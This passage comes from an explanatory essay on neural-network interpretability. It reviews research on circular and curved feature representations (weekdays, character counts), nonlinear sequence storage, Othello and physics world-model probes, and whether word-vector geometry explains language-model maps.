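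A feature is irreducible if no rotation can split it into independent parts or a mixture of lower-dimensional features. Points spread evenly around a unit circle are an example. If the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1, so the coordinates aren't independent. Rotating the circle doesn't change it, so this is true for any choice of axes. The points aren't a mixture either, because a share of them would then have to lie on one straight line, and a line crosses a circle at two points at most.

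Real activations are noisy, so the tests give scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

Engels and colleagues looked for candidates by grouping similar dictionary vectors from sparse autoencoders, since the sparsity penalty should make an autoencoder cover a circle with many vectors. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. In all three, the points followed calendar order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. They found few other interpretable examples, and don't know whether such features are rare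 or the method missed them.

### Two days after Saturday

A circle would be convenient for calendar arithmetic. Number the days from Monday (1) to Sunday (7) and place day n at an angle of n × 360/7 degrees. Saturday is then at 308.6°, with coordinates (0.623, −0.782). Moving on by two days is a rotation by 102.9°, whose cosine is −0.223 and whose sine is 0.975:

new first coordinate = −0.223 · 0.623 − 0.975 · (−0.782) ≈ 0.62

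new second coordinate = 0.975 · 0.623 − 0.223 · (−0.782) ≈ 0.78

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, with Sunday at 0°, moving two days forward from Saturday leads to 51.4°, which is Monday. On a straight line with Saturday at 6, adding 2 gives 8, and the network would still have to subtract 7 to get Monday's position, 1.

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered 8 and 10, so having the circles isn't enough for a model to do the arithmetic.

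For the two larger models, researchers moved the activation at the day's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The circle therefore contains most of the information these models use to identify the starting day.

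A model that represents the days of the week as a circle doesn't necessarily add days by rotating it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. When they copied the relevant subspace at layer 18 from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction made it complete ordinary sums with 14. The model likewise works out two days after Saturday as 6 + 2 = 8, and later layers convert 8 into Monday. The weekday circle was present at the day's own token. At the last token, where the model does the addition, probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to form by layer 18.

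The model's mistakes fit this account. With offsets of up to 24 months, it was always right when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but right only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. If the model were computing the answer by rotation, we would not expect its accuracy to drop when the sum passes 12.

Llama uses circles for the addition, but their periods are 2, 5, 10 and other numbers suited to decimal arithmetic. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. Llama uses the same circles for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Steering along them changed the answers as expected, though Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the activation matter too.

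In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to make its circular representations of numbers more regular, without rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on a harder set of month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about as much as with ordinary training on the answers. But copying only the improved circles into the original model gave an accuracy of 37.3%, so the training must also have changed something outside the planes that contain the circles.

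### Counting characters on a curve

Emails and source code often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to determine when the next word won't fit. It receives tokens without the page layout, so it has to count characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

The average activations for counts of 1 to 150 characters since the last line break formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A curve or surface along which a concept's values lie is called a representation manifold. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of a single "character count" direction. Erasing the six-dimensional subspace mainly harmed predictions where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average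 for one count with the average for another changed where the model broke the line.

One advantage of a curve is that it makes comparison easier. The model has to compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and attention compares vectors by their dot product. If each number were a distance along a line, the dot product would grow with the product of the two. A count of 45 on a 50-character line would score 2,250 and a count of 60 on a 100-character line would score 6,000, although only the first line is nearly full. Now put counts and widths on a circle instead, at 2° per character. If attention first rotates the count i forward by 10°, its dot product with the width k is

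cos(2° × (i + 5 − k)),

which is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, the parallel units of an attention step, that do something very similar. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths had a cosine of at most about 0.25. After one head's transformation, the vector for each count lined up almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width. One head alone couldn't tell 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets could.

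Representing counts along a curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without making the activation for 150 much longer than the one for 1. It also lets later layers pick out a middle range with a single weighted sum. Along a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall, so if dates lay on a line, it couldn't be highest for a middle decade such as the 1970s. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* fits a curve to release dates in Llama-2-7B. The curve roughly separates the decades in this way, and steering along it changes the years the model gives for songs, films and books.

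A sparse autoencoder represented the character count with ten features, each active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, that overlaps with its neighbours' ranges. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. In a list of the network's features, I would count the curve as one entry rather than listing the ten features separately, because they have little meaning apart from their order along it.

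### Distances along a curve

If a curve represents a quantity, one would hope that equal lengths along it stand for equal differences in the quantity. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, work out when this holds. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance d between any two of them, and assume that each value z has its own vector φ(z) of length 1, which changes continuously with z. They also assume that, for values close together, cosine similarity depends only on distance:

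φ(z)·φ(z′) = g(d²), where g(0) = 1 and g′(0) < 0.

The squared distance between the unit vectors φ(z) and φ(z′) is 2 − 2φ(z)·φ(z′), which for a small step is approximately −2g′(0)d². Every small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step between values. Adding up the steps gives the same ratio for the length of any path.

GPT-2 small's representations of the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but distances along the curve didn't match differences in years, as recent years were further apart. When Modell and colleagues measured time as log(2019 − year), using the year GPT-2 was released, distances along the curve and differences in time had a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about four times as long as the one from 1909 to 1919. For dates of the year in an OpenAI embedding model,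 the correlation was 0.97 without such an adjustment, and for colours the match was weaker.

The result for years is less impressive than it looks, because Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed. Some scale will always fit perfectly, since we could define the distance between two years as the length of the curve between them. The logarithm is at least simple, and testing it on another model would show whether it fits only this one.

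### Between Monday and Tuesday

Researchers draw the weekday circle by joining seven points, but the arcs might not represent anything, since it's unclear what could lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues saw signs that the arcs do have meaning. In Mistral 7B, the representation of "very late on Monday" was slightly closer to Tuesday, and that of "very early on Monday" was slightly closer to Sunday.

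In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the seven days of the week. They then steered the model by moving its activation along the curve. The model's prediction passed gradually from each day to the next, whereas steering in a straight line made the prediction jump between days that aren't neighbours. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's predictions, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances.

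Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim challenged the continuous interpretation in *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026). Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28 of 32, so close to the output that blending two activations might simply blend the two predictions. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead, the output changed in steps, hardly at all near each day and quickly between days. They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 affects layer 28, and found seven zones of low sensitivity, one for each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the circle like spokes. Earlier studies had found low sensitivity in regions where a network's real activations lie.

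They then looked for anything the model might represent along the arcs between neighbouring days. Prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}" moved the activation mostly at right angles to the weekday plane. Within the plane, clock times shifted it by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by little more than a minute, while an equally large push in the "late–early" direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

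Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the arcs between days either. In sentences such as "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the spoke for one of the days but moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre.

In 32,799 web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations were widely scattered across the plane. Most of this scatter came from the context, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues showed this by replacing the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracting the average of the seven activations. The typical scatter within a day fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven clusters.

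If weekdays were represented as a continuous quantity, some inputs should produce values between the days, and these should affect later layers as intermediate values. None of these tests found any, which favours seven discrete states. I find the tests with clock times and natural text more convincing than the sensitivity map. Averaged over all directions, sensitivity was higher between the days than at them by only 12% in Llama, 30% in Mistral and 1% in GPT-2 XL. For movements along the circle, the ratio was much larger in Llama (3.7) and Mistral (6.7), but only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Weekdays are also the case where discrete states are most likely, so the result may not extend to colours or character counts.

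Much of the earlier result still holds. The days are still in calendar order around a circle, and the successful interventions moved activations from one day's position to another's, which doesn't require anything in between. The case for irreducibility is slightly weaker, because a line through any two of seven points contains two-sevenths of them, which raises the mixture index.

The spokes also fit a one-dimensional account, in which each day has its own direction and the strength along it reflects the model's confidence. If the model simply added half of "Monday" to half of "Wednesday", the result would lie midway between their spokes. But the activations mostly stayed near one spoke or the other. The circle is better evidence that the model's ontology contains seven days in a cyclic order than that it contains a continuous quantity of time. A list of seven separate directions would leave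 out that order, which depends on how the directions are arranged.

### Sequences stored by size

Circular and curved features still occupy their own subspaces, but Csordás, Manning and colleagues found features that do not (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). They trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and repeat them in order. After reading the input, the network has to hold the whole sequence in a single vector.

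The smallest networks give each token a direction and each position a size. Suppose a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), with scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the first, second and third positions. The sequence b, a, a becomes

(0, 1) + 0.1 · (1, 0) + 0.01 · (1, 0) = (0.11, 1).

The second entry is the largest, so the network outputs b and subtracts (0, 1). That leaves (0.11, 0), so the next token is a. Subtracting (0.1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0), which gives the last a. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

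No linear probe can recover the second token directly. The first entry is 0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11 when that token is *a*, and 0.00, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01 when it is *b*. In increasing order, the values alternate between pairs for *b* and pairs for *a*, so no single threshold separates them. The second entry adds no information because it is always 1.11 minus the first.

Csordás and colleagues tested this explanation by trying to replace tokens in the stored sequence. They either swapped subspaces or added the difference between two token vectors at the right scale. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

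| Entries in the state | A subspace for each position | A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | Scaled token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Larger networks had enough dimensions for separate subspaces and used them. To do the same, the smallest ones would have needed to distinguish 270 combinations of token and position in 64 dimensions or fewer. Language models also store more features than they have dimensions, so they might use similar representations, but Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers. An onion representation also suits only sequences that the network recalls in a fixed order.

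### Which claims survive

The onion representation is a counterexample to the strong hypothesis that all features are directions, even if subspaces are allowed too. It is still consistent with some linear claims, because the activation is a sum of vectors, with (0.1, 0) standing for "a in second place". In Garg and colleagues' terms, the toy version satisfies linear representation but not linear accessibility. The other findings in the table conflict with narrower claims.

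| Finding | Claim it contradicts | Claim it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for days and months | Every feature is a single direction with a strength | Features are subspaces that add together |
| Curve for character counts | If a linear probe reads a quantity accurately, its values lie along a line | A linear probe can read the quantity |
| Seven spokes | Positions between the days represent intermediate values | Each day has a definite place in a plane |
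| Onion representations | Every feature has its own direction or subspace | Many features do, including token positions in larger networks |

Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Like the original hypothesis, this broader version needs a limit on what counts as a feature, and requiring features to be irreducible and low-dimensional provides one. But the two irreducibility tests use only the distribution of activations, so they don't show whether the network computes with the feature. Llama's weekday circle could pass both tests, even though the model does calendar arithmetic on its circles for decimal numbers.

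## Whether networks track states and rules: games, maps and physics

Researchers can write down the complete state of a board game and all its rules, and compare both with what they find inside a network. They can't do this for the subject matter of ordinary text, so much of the evidence about world models comes from small networks trained on games, especially Othello.

### A board from lists of moves

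Othello has 64 squares and starts with four discs in the centre. Black and White take turns to add a disc. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but a disc can change colour many times, so working out its current colour requires keeping track of those changes.

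In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue such lists with a legal move. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and nothing in the data indicated that C4 and C5 are neighbours, or that there is a board at all. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on unseen games.

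They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with errors that never fell below 20%, compared with 27 to 29% on an untrained network. Adding a hidden layer to the probes cut the error to 1.7% at the seventh layer of the trained network, but it was still 26.2% at the same layer of the untrained one, so the probes weren't just computing the board from the moves on their own.

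To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed single squares in its activations. Suppose it is Black's turn and three neighbouring squares in a row are empty, white and black. Black can play on the empty square, because that traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, the move would be illegal unless it trapped a white disc in another direction. The researchers adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe classified the middle square as black, then let the network continue. They had to repeat the edit at five consecutive layers, because later layers partly restored the original disc.

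They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and counted as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. Over 1,000 tests, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 tests, the edited board could not arise in any legal game, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have learned from its training games which moves follow such boards, although each board differed from the original in only one square.

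### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was fundamentally non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, attributed this result to the way the squares had been labelled. They studied the same network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Linear probes using these labels classified about 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for probes using black, white and empty.

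A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The colour of the disc is then

c = m · t,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. An activation that contains m and t determines the colour, but no weighted sum of the two can recover it. A probe with a hidden layer can, because it can compute the product. The score of 75% fits this account. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would score 53 + 47/2, or about 76%.

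Editing the board also became simpler. Adding the "mine" vector for a square at each layer turned an opponent's disc into the player's own, with 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" vector removed a disc, with 0.02 errors. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that took information only from the player's own moves, or only from the opponent's. This suggests that the network itself uses the categories "mine" and "yours".

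Recoding discs by ownership instead of colour changes the predicates applied to the squares but not the squares themselves, so in Quine's terms it changes the ideology and keeps the ontology. People describe discs by colour because a disc's colour doesn't depend on whose turn it is. But a network that predicts legal moves can use one rule for both players if it represents discs by ownership. A failed probe may therefore only mean that the network classifies things differently from the researcher, even when the researcher's labels seem as natural as black and white. This kind of mistake must be much harder to notice in language, where nobody has a full list of reasonable labels.

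The new probes impose categories too, since they assume 64 squares with three possible values each. Nanda and colleagues found another direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. A flip is a change to the board, so a researcher who probed only for the board's current state would have missed this direction.

### Many small rules

A network could represent the board correctly without having learned the general rule for capturing discs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) cites a 2024 forum post that described an Othello network as a bag of heuristics without a coherent world model. One such heuristic might be that if a player has just played on D3, D4 holds an opponent's disc and D5 holds the player's own, then the disc on D4 becomes the player's. Instead of a single rule that covers every line on the board, the network might have hundreds of these heuristics,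 which together give the right answer on nearly every board it is given.

This objection concerns how the network gets from the moves to the board. The interventions test the next step, from the board to the legal moves, so their success doesn't depend on how the network computed the board. Even if it used a large collection of local rules, these could produce a correct board that later layers use as a state. But the local rules would be less general than the real rule. Someone who understood capturing could keep playing on a ten-by-ten board, but rules tied to particular squares would be of little use on the new ones.

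Some shortcuts seem not to use the board at all. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the network first had the whole board right with the layer at which it first had the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first. This became more common towards the end, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move anyway. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors on average. The network probably combines several methods, only some of which need the full board.

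All of this evidence comes from one small transformer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on language often made the models worse. On championship games, for example, 5.6% of GPT-2's predictions were illegal when it was trained from scratch, compared with 13.6% when it was first pretrained on language.

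Yuan and Søgaard then looked for linear maps from one model's final activations to another's. After mapping, the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.97, depending on the pair of models, the games and the method. Yuan and Søgaard consider this more direct evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, but that seems too generous. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and 27 to 38% of their predictions on random games were still illegal. Models that predict similar moves should also have similar activations just before the output, whatever their earlier layers compute. The retest is good evidence that many designs can learn to play legally, but the evidence for an internal board still comes mainly from the probes and interventions.

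### Simulated games and scrambled cubes

Other networks learn to simulate a game from images of it. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes two of these, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND produces each new frame by gradually removing noise from an image. The table gives the R² of the best linear probes.

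| Property | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, position of the paddle | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Breakout, horizontal position of the ball | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Breakout, vertical position of the ball | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Pong, position of the ball | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The paddle result reveals little about the networks, because a linear probe can read the paddle's position almost as well from raw pixels. The ball result is more informative, because the same kind of probe failed completely to find the ball from Breakout's pixels. But in IRIS, a probe on the component that turns frames into tokens already reached an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer added only 0.02. The probes therefore mostly measure how well the network locates the ball in a picture. Probing for the ball's velocity would better test whether the network tracks motion, because a single frame doesn't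 show velocity.

Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and found that larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97. This is weak evidence that the network uses those directions, because Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measurement also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place.

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to produce the moves that solve a scrambled Rubik's Cube, without seeing the cube again after each move. They trained some networks only on the moves. They also trained others to report the colour of every square after each move, either before or during the training on moves. Linear probes read the current cube more accurately in this second group. When the researchers replaced one cube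 with another in the activations, these networks were also more likely to choose a good move for the new cube.

After further training by reinforcement learning, the networks that had trained only on moves solved 16.9% of 3×3 cubes. Those that had practised reporting the cube's state before training on moves solved 27.9%, and those that had practised it while training on moves solved 29.6%. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained 41 networks for each size of cube and varied only the amount of this practice. Networks with more accurate probes gained more from reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.80 for 2×2 cubes and 0.35 for 3×3 cubes. Excluding the networks with the least accurate probes raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84.

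The researchers trained the better networks to report the cube's state, so these results don't show that such representations emerge unprompted. They do suggest a limit on what emerges, because networks trained only to predict moves represented the cube less accurately than they could have made use of. Othello may be a favourable case, since predicting a legal move almost always depends on knowing which player owns which discs.

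### Maps that a prompt defines

Language models seem to represent some spatial relations without any special training. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes on Llama 3.2 could tell relations such as "above" and "left" apart almost perfectly. At layer 24, the vector for "left" nearly matched the negated vector for "right", with a cosine of 0.96. The cosine was only 0.45 for "above" and "below", and 0.11 for "in front" and "behind". All three rose to at least 0.97 after the researchers projected the vectors onto a few directions of greatest variation. But this projection removes most of the dimensions in which the vectors could fail to be opposites, so the full-space figures are the better guide.

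A prompt can also define a new world. In one example, each square of a 16-square grid is assigned an unrelated word, such as "city" or "wing". The prompt lists the words passed on a random walk between neighbouring squares, but never mentions a grid. Earlier work found that a model's activations for these words gradually take on the grid's layout. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in four open models, then tested whether the models could use that layout.

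Lepori and colleagues gave the models several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two squares down", and asked them to apply it to a new word. Accuracy on the 16-square grid was about 40%. When the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, some models scored over 75%, so difficulty with the rule explains only part of the failure. The models even struggled to predict the next word of the walk when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a separate reply, although the grid was equally clear in their activations. The researchers call a representation inert in a context if it can be read there but plays no causal role in the response. The leading reasoning models of the time, which could write out their intermediate steps, had only limited success with the rules.

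In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found a way to get models to make more use of such a map. They placed worked examples before the question. Each example had a random walk over a differently labelled grid, some pairs of words and the right answers. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families, but linear probes could identify which squares of the final grid were neighbours about equally well with no examples and with 32. Compared with removing random subspaces of the same size, removing the map from the activations did more damage when there were examples. The examples therefore seem to have made the models use a map that they were already building.

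Probes fitted on prompts with many examples failed on prompts with none, because the model encoded the same map partly in different directions. A single fixed direction therefore can't represent "the next square to the right" in every prompt. Matsutani and colleagues don't attribute the whole improvement to the map, since the model may also have learned shortcuts from the examples, such as ruling out words that can't be the answer.

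### Streets that don't exist

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was possible. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it included streets that don't exist, some running in impossible directions or passing over other streets. The networks also performed badly when forced to take detours.

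Checking one turn at a time can miss such problems because even a lost driver can go straight on at most corners. The researchers therefore compared whole sequences of turns. Two routes that end at the same corner, heading for the same destination, should allow exactly the same continuations. If the network allows different ones, it is treating one corner as several. Routes that end at different corners should eventually allow different continuations, and a network that doesn't distinguish them is treating several corners as one.

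When the researchers added random errors to routes from the true map, the map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like the real city than the one reconstructed from the network's routes. This is evidence against the idea that the network has a coherent map and only makes occasional mistakes when using it. The activations could still contain directions that represent latitude or neighbourhood, since the study tested what the networks produced.

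### From Kepler to Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that it moves in an ellipse around the sun. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses, and people could also apply them to new problems. Vafa and colleagues ask whether a network that predicts sequences has also learned underlying laws that apply to new problems. Their inductive bias probe, which they apply to Othello, tests how a network tends to generalize when it learns a new task from very few examples.

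1. Choose the state that the network supposedly models. Here it is the board, so two lists of moves are in the same state if they lead to the same board.
2. Invent a task that depends only on the state. Give each board a label of 0 or 1 at random, and collect 100 lists of moves with the labels of their boards.
3. Train a copy of the network on these 100 examples.
4. Use the copy to predict labels for other lists of moves.
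5. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.
6. Compare the predictions for pairs of lists across all the copies.

A single prediction can't be wrong if the board wasn't among the examples, since its label could be either 0 or 1. But a network that thinks in terms of boards should give two lists the same label whenever they lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. The two scores are

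R = P(same prediction | same state) and D = P(different predictions | different states).

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They also tested a much simpler world, in which a token moves left or right along a line of five positions. The table compares a transformer with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

| Network | Earlier training | Line, R | Line, D | Othello, R | Othello, D |
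|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | Next move | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | None | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | Next move | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training on Othello games didn't make the transformer treat move lists that lead to the same board more alike, and it made different boards harder to tell apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the copies were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards had the same legal moves. This likely explains the second result, since training had rewarded the network only for predicting legal moves, and telling such boards apart would have earned little extra reward.

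For the physics test, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then gave copies of it small tasks that depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine the orbits in Newton's theory. The copies often made similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in similar states.

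In a more direct test, they trained the network to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network had the correct force for 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. After training it on forces from many more systems, the researchers used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they gave a simple model the true state instead, it recovered Newton's law every time.

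A network that sees only positions has little basis for estimating a planet's mass, because a planet is so light compared with its sun that its mass hardly affects its orbit. This might explain some of the network's errors, but it can't explain the poor predictions for our solar system. There, Vafa and colleagues had scaled the forces within each orbit, which removes the masses and leaves only the direction and the inverse square of the distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' movements, but the best formula was m₁ divided by eʳ, which is still wrong.

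### The board and the order of the moves

Probes recovered the Othello board from the activations, and interventions showed that a network used it. But the inductive bias probe suggests that similar networks don't rely on the board when they learn something new. An artificial example shows how a single network can have all three properties.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 or −1, depending on the board, and the second is 5 or −5, depending on the order of the moves that led to that board. The later layers use only the first entry to find legal moves. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) reads the board perfectly, and editing the first entry changes the predicted moves to match the edited board.

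Suppose we train a new linear output to label the first board 1 and the second −1, using only two examples, (1, 5) and (−1, −5). If the weights start at zero, gradient training makes them proportional to (1, 5), because the second entry differs more between the two examples. The activation (1, −5) also represents the first board, but its score with weights (1, 5) is 1·1 + 5·(−5) = −24, so the output labels it −1. Two lists of moves that lead to the same board therefore get different labels. Training on more examples, with each board reached by different move orders, would correct the mistake.

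Vafa and colleagues' Othello test used 210 openings that contained the same ten moves in different orders, so a network couldn't succeed just by detecting which moves had occurred. A transformer can access every earlier move, whereas a recurrent network has only a running summary of them. That might be why all the recurrent designs did better than the transformer on the line of positions.

So a state can be decodable from a network even when transfer fails, because the network may represent the state without using it to guide new learning. But the failures do count against the stronger claim that a network which has learned to predict Othello moves has organised everything it has learned about the game around the board. If the board were central to the network's ontology, we would expect the network to use it for new problems too. Matsutani and colleagues' result makes this more a matter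 of degree, since worked examples led models to use a map they had barely used before.

Per-square probe accuracy may also overstate how completely the network represents the board. If errors were independent, a probe with 99.6% accuracy per square would get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴). When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output whole boards, the boards often contained errors that didn't affect which moves were legal.

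The physics result also doesn't show that the orbit network lacks an ontology. Kepler's astronomy had planets, positions and ellipses but no gravitational force, and it made excellent predictions. The inductive bias probe only tests world models that the researchers propose, so it can't discover the one that the network has. The changing formulas suggest that the network has no fixed quantity corresponding to force, but it may still represent simpler quantities, such as a planet's velocity or its distance from the sun.

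Running both kinds of test on the orbit network would help settle this. Researchers could fit linear probes for position and velocity, then train a small model to predict the force from the probes' readings alone. If the small model recovered Newton's law, the network encoded the information needed to calculate the force but didn't rely on it when learning about force. If the probes' readings were poor, the network was probably predicting orbits in some other way.

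## Whether the geometry reflects the world or only text

A language model never encounters a city or a winter, only texts about them. The directions, circles and maps in its activations might therefore reflect nothing more than how people use words. The argument for this view has four steps:

1. Simple word vectors have the same geometry as the activations of language models.
2. Those vectors come from co-occurrence statistics alone, that is, from counts of how often words appear near each other.
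3. A summary of such counts is not a model of the world.
4. So the geometry is no evidence that a language model has a model of the world.

### Maps without a language model

To test whether word vectors have the same geometry, Barenholtz took the places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's study and replaced Llama-2's activations with fixed word vectors. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe give each word the same vector in every sentence, and he averaged the vectors of the words in each name. Because these averages can't distinguish two towns with the same name, he also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, learned from the words around links to the article and from its links with other articles. The table compares linear probes on the same unseen names.

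| Vectors | Latitude and longitude, R² | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 and 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors have an advantage because someone has already identified the right place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to infer it from the name. They still show that word associations are enough to produce most of the probes' accuracy. But Llama-2's typical error for places is less than a third of the article vectors' error, so the two geometries match only roughly.

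Barenholtz also looked for words whose vectors are closest to those of eastern or western places. Eastern places were closer to British spellings, such as "organising" and "centred", and western places to words like "purdue" and "anaheim". A probe can use such associations to predict longitude, even though spelling is not itself a geographic property.

Probes on Llama-2 seem to rely largely on the same associations. Subtracting the part of the model's activations that a linear map could predict from the word vectors lowered the R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing random directions that accounted for the same share of the variance had almost no effect. The overlap could still be mostly country information, since the word vectors and the activations both encode which country a place is in.

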